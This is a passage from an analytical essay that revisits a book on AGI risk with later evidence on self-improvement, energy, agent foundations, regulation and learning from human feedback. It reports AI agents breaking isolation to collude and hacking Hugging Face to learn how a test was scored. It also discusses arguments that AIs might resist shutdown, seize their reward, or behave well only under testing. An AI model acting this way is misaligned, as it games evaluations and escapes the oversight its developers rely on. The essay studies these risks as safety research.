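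Another of his arguments has aged less well. He wrote that exponential growth in computing power had brought at best steady, linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, and he invited believers to produce a plausible measure that rose exponentially. METR published one in 2025. It called the measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year, and the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

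This meets Thorstad's challenge for software tasks, but a 20-hour task is not necessarily ten times as hard as a two-hour one. Companies also spent far more on computing and staff over the same period, so rapid growth in output does not by itself show whether returns are diminishing.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* counts both. In a simplified version of the reasoning, let R be all the research done so far, and let the quality of AI software be R^r, where r measures the returns. Once AIs do the research, better software means proportionately more research per month, so R grows at a rate of R^r. Percentage growth slows down if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1 (exponential growth), and keeps speeding up if r is above 1. In the last case, R reaches infinity at a finite date in the model.

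Each doubling of quality takes more research than the one before, whatever the value of r. If r is 2, it takes about 1.4 times as much, but the AI workforce is twice as productive by then, so the doubling takes about 30% less time. Thorstad's fishing pond is thus compatible with an intelligence explosion, as long as the fishermen improve faster than the fish get harder to catch.

Forethought's researchers compared the past speed of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers grew, which favours an intelligence explosion. But that number is a rough measure of research effort, because it leaves out the computing power used in experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

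A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, described a model with much slower growth. If designing machines is like playing chess, where each increase in computing power adds less skill than the last, the growth rate of intelligence might be proportional only to its logarithm. Intelligence at time T would then be roughly T log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. The author found chess-like returns very plausible but acknowledged that nobody could be sure.

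Toby Ord, a philosopher, identified a different obstacle in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. In the algebra above, every improvement helps with the next one at once. In practice, a company has to run experiments and train a new model, which can take months. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. METR's shrinking doubling times would fit that kind of growth as well as they fit an explosion, and they would also fit a temporary surge in spending.

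### Energy

In his chapter, Peacock argues that believers in a singularity, including Kurzweil, underestimate climate change, resource depletion and technology's dependence on a healthy biosphere. He would rather foster human ingenuity than count on future AI to solve these problems. It is too early to judge whether AI will solve climate change, but we can ask whether energy is likely to limit AI.

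Stiefel and Coggan think energy use will prevent superintelligence on present-day chips. In *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that these chips are orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than brains, and that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population of people, which multiplies the energy it needs.

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 1.5% of the world's total, and expected this to more than double by 2030. The 2024 figure is an average of 47 gigawatts, enough for over two billion brains at 20 watts each. El Capitan performs about 59 billion operations per second for each watt. If every data centre were as efficient, together they would match about 28 million brains on the lower estimate of the brain's computing power and 28,000 on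 the higher one.

Stiefel and Coggan are therefore right that chips are very inefficient by this measure. But even 28,000 brains' worth of tireless researchers could greatly speed up AI research, and chips built for AI do more operations per watt because they use less precise arithmetic. The comparison also assumes that a machine needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work. METR found that models running on present-day chips already seem to be speeding up research at Anthropic.

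A similar argument held that computers would need about 40 doublings in efficiency, a trillionfold improvement. Anders Sandberg replied in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that few if any AI developers believe they must keep current designs, and that a superintelligence that arrives late is still a problem. In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, he adds that the energy needed depends on which singularity one means. If efficiency improves faster than demand grows, accelerating change could even use less energy over time. Some energy use is physically unavoidable, since even very efficient computers have to erase errors.

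For the next few years, energy seems more likely to slow machines' self-improvement than to stop it. It can slow a hardware overhang or a speed explosion, because both need many machines. It constrains software improvements less, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

### Hard or soft so far

The book's definition of a hard takeoff counts time only from when an AGI exists. The Decoder reported in June that, according to Anthropic, no AI had yet designed its own successor without people, but this could happen sooner than most institutions were prepared for. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those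 models was low.

AI development in 2026 resembles the mixed case that Sotala and Yampolskiy described, in which people and AIs develop AI together and the human share of the work slows progress. They deserve credit for describing it. There is less support for the idea that self-improvement fizzles out after a few rounds, as in Yampolskiy's compiler example, since AI's contribution was still growing in the autumn. But people were still involved and spending kept rising, so nobody has yet seen the returns when AIs do all the research. A gradual start would also not rule out a sudden takeoff later, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that ten calm years before a breakthrough could create a false sense of security.

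METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. One way to check would be to compare Anthropic's figures for the share of research Claude leads and the pace at which its models improve. If Claude led 80% of the research, the simple version of Amdahl's law would allow a fivefold speed-up. If the models were still improving at only twice the old pace by then, that would be good evidence for Thorstad's argument.

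## What the book proposed to do about the risk, and what was done

In the book, Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a powerful AGI could threaten humanity's survival without being hostile, just by being indifferent to what people value. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an AGI can't reach its goal if somebody switches it off first. Even an AGI whose only goal was to play better chess would therefore have reasons to take over other computers, copy itself and resist anyone who tried to stop it. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had both made this argument earlier.

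Armstrong's example, in The Next Web's *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014), is a superintelligent anti-virus program for email whose goal is to stop as many emailed viruses as possible. It could do this by killing everybody and shutting down every computer. A rule against letting people die might not help much, because the program could instead keep everyone on feeding drips in concrete bunkers ten kilometres underground. Elon Musk gave a similar warning that October, which Geier (2014) reported in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*.

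Armstrong called the example "sort of silly". Sotala and Yampolskiy think a program clever enough to kill everybody would probably understand what its makers meant, but say it could understand their values without sharing them, as people who disagree about politics can. Choosing which values a machine should have is also hard. If it had to satisfy as many human preferences as possible, it might alter people's brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide.

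Some people accept that all this is possible but think it is too uncertain to act on. Armstrong replies that they are the confident ones, since believing that AI will be safe takes far more evidence than anyone has. In the 2014 interview he compared AI with climate change, where more uncertainty also means a higher chance of very bad outcomes. This is a good reply to anyone who infers safety from ignorance, but it doesn't help much in choosing a precaution.

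### Sotala and Yampolskiy's shortlist

The chapter on responses sorts possible precautions by where the safety comes from. Society can act, for example by regulating research, fitting AGIs into its laws and markets, or banning them. Developers can place external limits on what a machine can do, or design it so that its own goals lead it to behave well.

Sotala and Yampolskiy find serious faults in most proposals. Robin Hanson, for instance, wanted laws that both people and AGIs had an interest in keeping, so that people could live off their property like pensioners. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer with economic historian Gregory Clark's example of British working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Every horse could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage no longer covered the cost of its feed.

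For the near term, they thought four approaches were worth pursuing, including regulation. They supported regulation mainly because they thought one of the worst possible situations was an arms race, in which every developer takes risks for fear that a rival will do so first. Governments had regulated other dangerous technologies, and people had already proposed ways to regulate AGI, including review boards like those that vet medical experiments and a treaty under which states would halt research that worried an expert panel. But a single country outside the treaty could defeat it, and nobody had a clear test for which research was dangerous.

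Merging with machines, through brain implants or by running human minds on computers, could reduce the AGIs' advantage and give people more time. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that it would be possible before AGI arrived or that it would let people keep up with AGIs for long. Confinement, which restricts an AGI's contact with the outside world, seemed useful for machines of limited intelligence but unsafe to rely on with superhuman ones.

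The fourth approach was to design AGIs that are easier to control. For example, an AGI might get nearly its maximum reward just for receiving a signal that people could cut off, so it would gain very little by rebelling. According to a footnote, this could also teach it to hide its misbehaviour. Another weakness of all these designs is that they only help if the team building the AGI is careful.

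For the long term, Sotala and Yampolskiy put most hope in value learning, where an AI learns what people value instead of having programmers write it down. They thought it would be the most reliable approach if anyone could make it work, because it accounts for the complexity of human values. In Yudkowsky's ambitious version, the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Working this out for everyone might take an impossible amount of computing, and the AI would have to be safe before it had finished learning. Their second choice was human-like AI. Copying the brain's mechanisms looked easier, but a small error in the copy might produce very different values, and even accurate copies of people might abuse power.

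They rejected the simpler idea of rewarding an AGI whenever it behaves well, because the AGI might behave well in tests but differently elsewhere, and it would always have a reason to seize control of the reward.

### The agent foundations agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wanted to lay the theoretical groundwork for safe designs. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would be unsafe to leave to an AI.

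Soares and Fallenstein thought testing alone could never justify enough confidence. In an experiment from 2002, a search program that was supposed to design an oscillator instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers, a possibility nobody had thought to rule out. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of the ideal solution for general intelligence, like the one Claude Shannon provided for chess in 1950. No computer can search every possible chess game, but the idea of such a search explains why practical chess programs work.

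One of their problems is logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory deals with ignorance about the world, such as tomorrow's weather, but assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of what it already knows. Under that assumption, if there is a proof that P and NP differ, the probability must be 100%, and Aaronson's 96% is a mistake. Yet his number is sensible, because he has not found a proof. An AI faces the same difficulty whenever it has to judge what a program, such as its own redesigned successor, will do without running it.

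Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI largely solved a theoretical version of this problem in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm treats probabilities as prices, so a statement with a 96% probability costs 96 cents and pays a dollar if it proves true. The algorithm adjusts its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. It is far too slow to use in a real AI.

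Another problem is designing an agent that accepts correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values finishing its task at 10 and being off at 0, and that there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off. Its expected value is 5 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch. Armstrong had suggested in 2010 making an AI indifferent to being switched off. If being off is also worth 10, the AI gains nothing by disabling the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working, and it might build a helper without one. If being off is worth 11, the AI would try to get itself switched off.

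The agenda attracted a fair amount of interest at first. A 2016 newsletter on the Future of Life Institute site announced *Safely Interruptible Agents*, in which Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind studied how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Mallah (2017) drew heavily on the agenda for a map of safety research, although he also used a separate MIRI agenda about machine learning.

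MIRI gradually lost faith in technical solutions. From 2018 it kept most new research private, and in 2020 it reported too little progress on this work. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left that year. In an interview with Wilbin in October 2025, the MIRI researcher Max Harms said that stopping the race to superintelligence was of the utmost importance. He also proposed training an AI whose only goal was to accept correction. Soares and Fallenstein had listed getting AI to accept correction as a problem to start on at once eleven years earlier, but almost nobody had tested Harms's idea in practice.

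### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016) used a fault tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, a journal paper related to their chapter. Engineers use fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The tree has the disaster at the top and its possible causes below, joined by AND gates, where every cause has to occur for the event above to happen, or OR gates, where one is enough.

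In Barrett and Baum's tree, six conditions must all hold before a superintelligence causes a catastrophe. They gave no probabilities because they thought the numbers too uncertain. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, and each applies only if the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| A self-improving AI can become superintelligent | 80% |
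| People build an AI that can improve itself in this way | 50% |
| Containment fails | 50% |
| People's attempts to give it safe goals fail | 50% |
| It does not make its own goals safe | 90% |
| Nothing deters it from acting unsafely | 90% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions gives about 8%. Halving any one probability halves the result, so someone with a limited budget should look for the one that is cheapest to halve. Barrett and Baum also link conditions to measures that might change them, such as review boards or more safety research.

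The result depends heavily on whether the gates are AND or OR, and Barrett and Baum marked some of them "AND/OR?" because nobody knew which was right. Suppose people try to make an AI's goals safe both before launch and while it improves itself, and each attempt independently fails half the time. If one success is enough, the goals are unsafe 25% of the time and the total falls to 4%. If both attempts must succeed, the goals are unsafe 75% of the time and the total is 12%.

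The conditions are also connected. A company that is careless about containment will probably be careless about goals too. If those two failures always came together, the original total would double to 16%. The tree also covers only one kind of disaster. It leaves out the gradual route Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, in which people hand more and more decisions to AGIs until they can no longer take them back.

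### Was it too early?

All of this work faced the objection that it was premature. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who considered ethical concern a scarce resource that nobody should waste on unlikely futures, and others who expected later work to be more useful because it could fit the AGI that people were building. They replied that people think asteroid defence worth studying, even though the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact this century is only about 0.1% on a high estimate of one every hundred thousand years. AGI within a century seemed to them much more likely.

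Siskind's essay *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* (2015), written under his pen name Scott Alexander, makes the case for early safety research without giving a date. He argues that people will eventually build human-level AI, that much more capable AI will follow, and that humanity's survival will then depend on that AI's goals. If useful research is possible now, he thinks it unwise to wait until the need is clear and immediate, because a hard takeoff might leave no time and an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so. His *Superintelligence FAQ* addresses the related complaint that AIs "aren't as smart as rats".

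The weak step in the argument is the claim that useful research was possible in 2015. Siskind pointed to problems that people could study without the AI, such as a machine that tampers with its own reward, and that problem did turn out to matter. Logical uncertainty has so far mattered much less to the systems that companies built, so the objectors had a point about some of the work. But they were wrong about the time available, and a field that started only when chatbots became popular would have had very few experienced people.

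Ten years later Siskind did co-write a forecast with dates, *AI 2027* (April 2025), with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. His main job was to make the text readable. In the scenario, an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and trains an AI that only appears to share its goals. It ends either with the company racing on until AI kills everyone or with people slowing down in time. The forecasters later postponed their own dates, then returned them to 2027.

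### Regulation and promises

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation unlikely in the near future, because most academics did not take AGI seriously as a threat. They cited Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's suggestion that changing this might take an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, came close to being one.

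The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks, and its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Neither law resembles the proposed treaty or requires a board to approve dangerous research in advance.

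The European threshold counts computation, which avoids the difficulty of defining dangerous AGI. This roughly works because the leading models need enormous data centres. Several writers in the survey had expected AGI to be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Sotala and Yampolskiy were rightly less sure, since advanced research tends to need large investments that somebody might notice.

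Companies also made promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 sixteen companies pledged not to develop or deploy models if they couldn't keep the risks below set limits. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded the team the following May. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

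Miller had warned about almost exactly this reasoning. According to the survey, he thought that the more developers there are, the more each will excuse its own risks by pointing to the others. Anthropic may still be right that a lone pause would achieve little. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited this decision among their reasons and counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

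Merging with machines has made little difference so far. Implants that let some paralysed people control a computer are very valuable to them, but do not help anyone keep up with AI. In 2014, Armstrong thought the timetable for copying human brains into computers was "a lot more solid" than the one for AI, but language models arrived first.

### Learning from human feedback

Companies adopted a partial form of value learning. Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in June 2017, a month after the book came out. In the paper's method, people repeatedly choose the better of two outputs, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r that predicts these choices. The predicted chance that someone prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), which is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when A leads by two points.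 The developers then train the AI to produce outputs that score highly.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed extending reward modeling to much more capable agents, and cited work by Soares and Fallenstein among earlier attempts to define the alignment problem. By 2022 OpenAI was using human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. Its raters preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a model over a hundred times larger that had not been.

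This combines the approach that Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured with one they rejected. The reward model learns what people like, but the AI is then rewarded for a high score, and it may find ways of scoring well that nobody wanted. Raters also choose what they approve of at a glance, which can be quite different from what they would want if they knew more.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a more careful version. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains that his machine would aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they were and learn about them from human behaviour. Unlike an AI trained to maximise a fixed score, such a machine would have a reason to accept correction, because a person reaching for the off switch reveals something about those preferences.

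The book's biggest omission is language models. Its technical chapters mostly describe an agent whose programmers must somehow define its goals in code. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that neural networks might learn moral principles too complicated for anyone to write down, but only as one idea among dozens. Models trained on a large part of everything people have written can easily tell that someone who wants fewer viruses does not want to be buried in a bunker, though understanding this does not guarantee that a machine will act on it. Armstrong's filter is therefore much less plausible as a literal story than it was in 2014.

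### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

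Sotala and Yampolskiy had listed breaking into other machines among the things an AGI might do in pursuit of an unrelated goal. They had also suggested that AGIs of similar design might coordinate unusually well. The incident seems to support both predictions. It also seems to support their distrust of training by reward, because an agent that cares about its score would benefit from knowing the scoring rules. But these agents were in the middle of a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked of them, and the incident is weaker evidence about what an agent would do on an ordinary task such as filtering email.

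The break-in also falls outside Barrett and Baum's tree, which covers only harm that follows the creation of a superintelligence. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.
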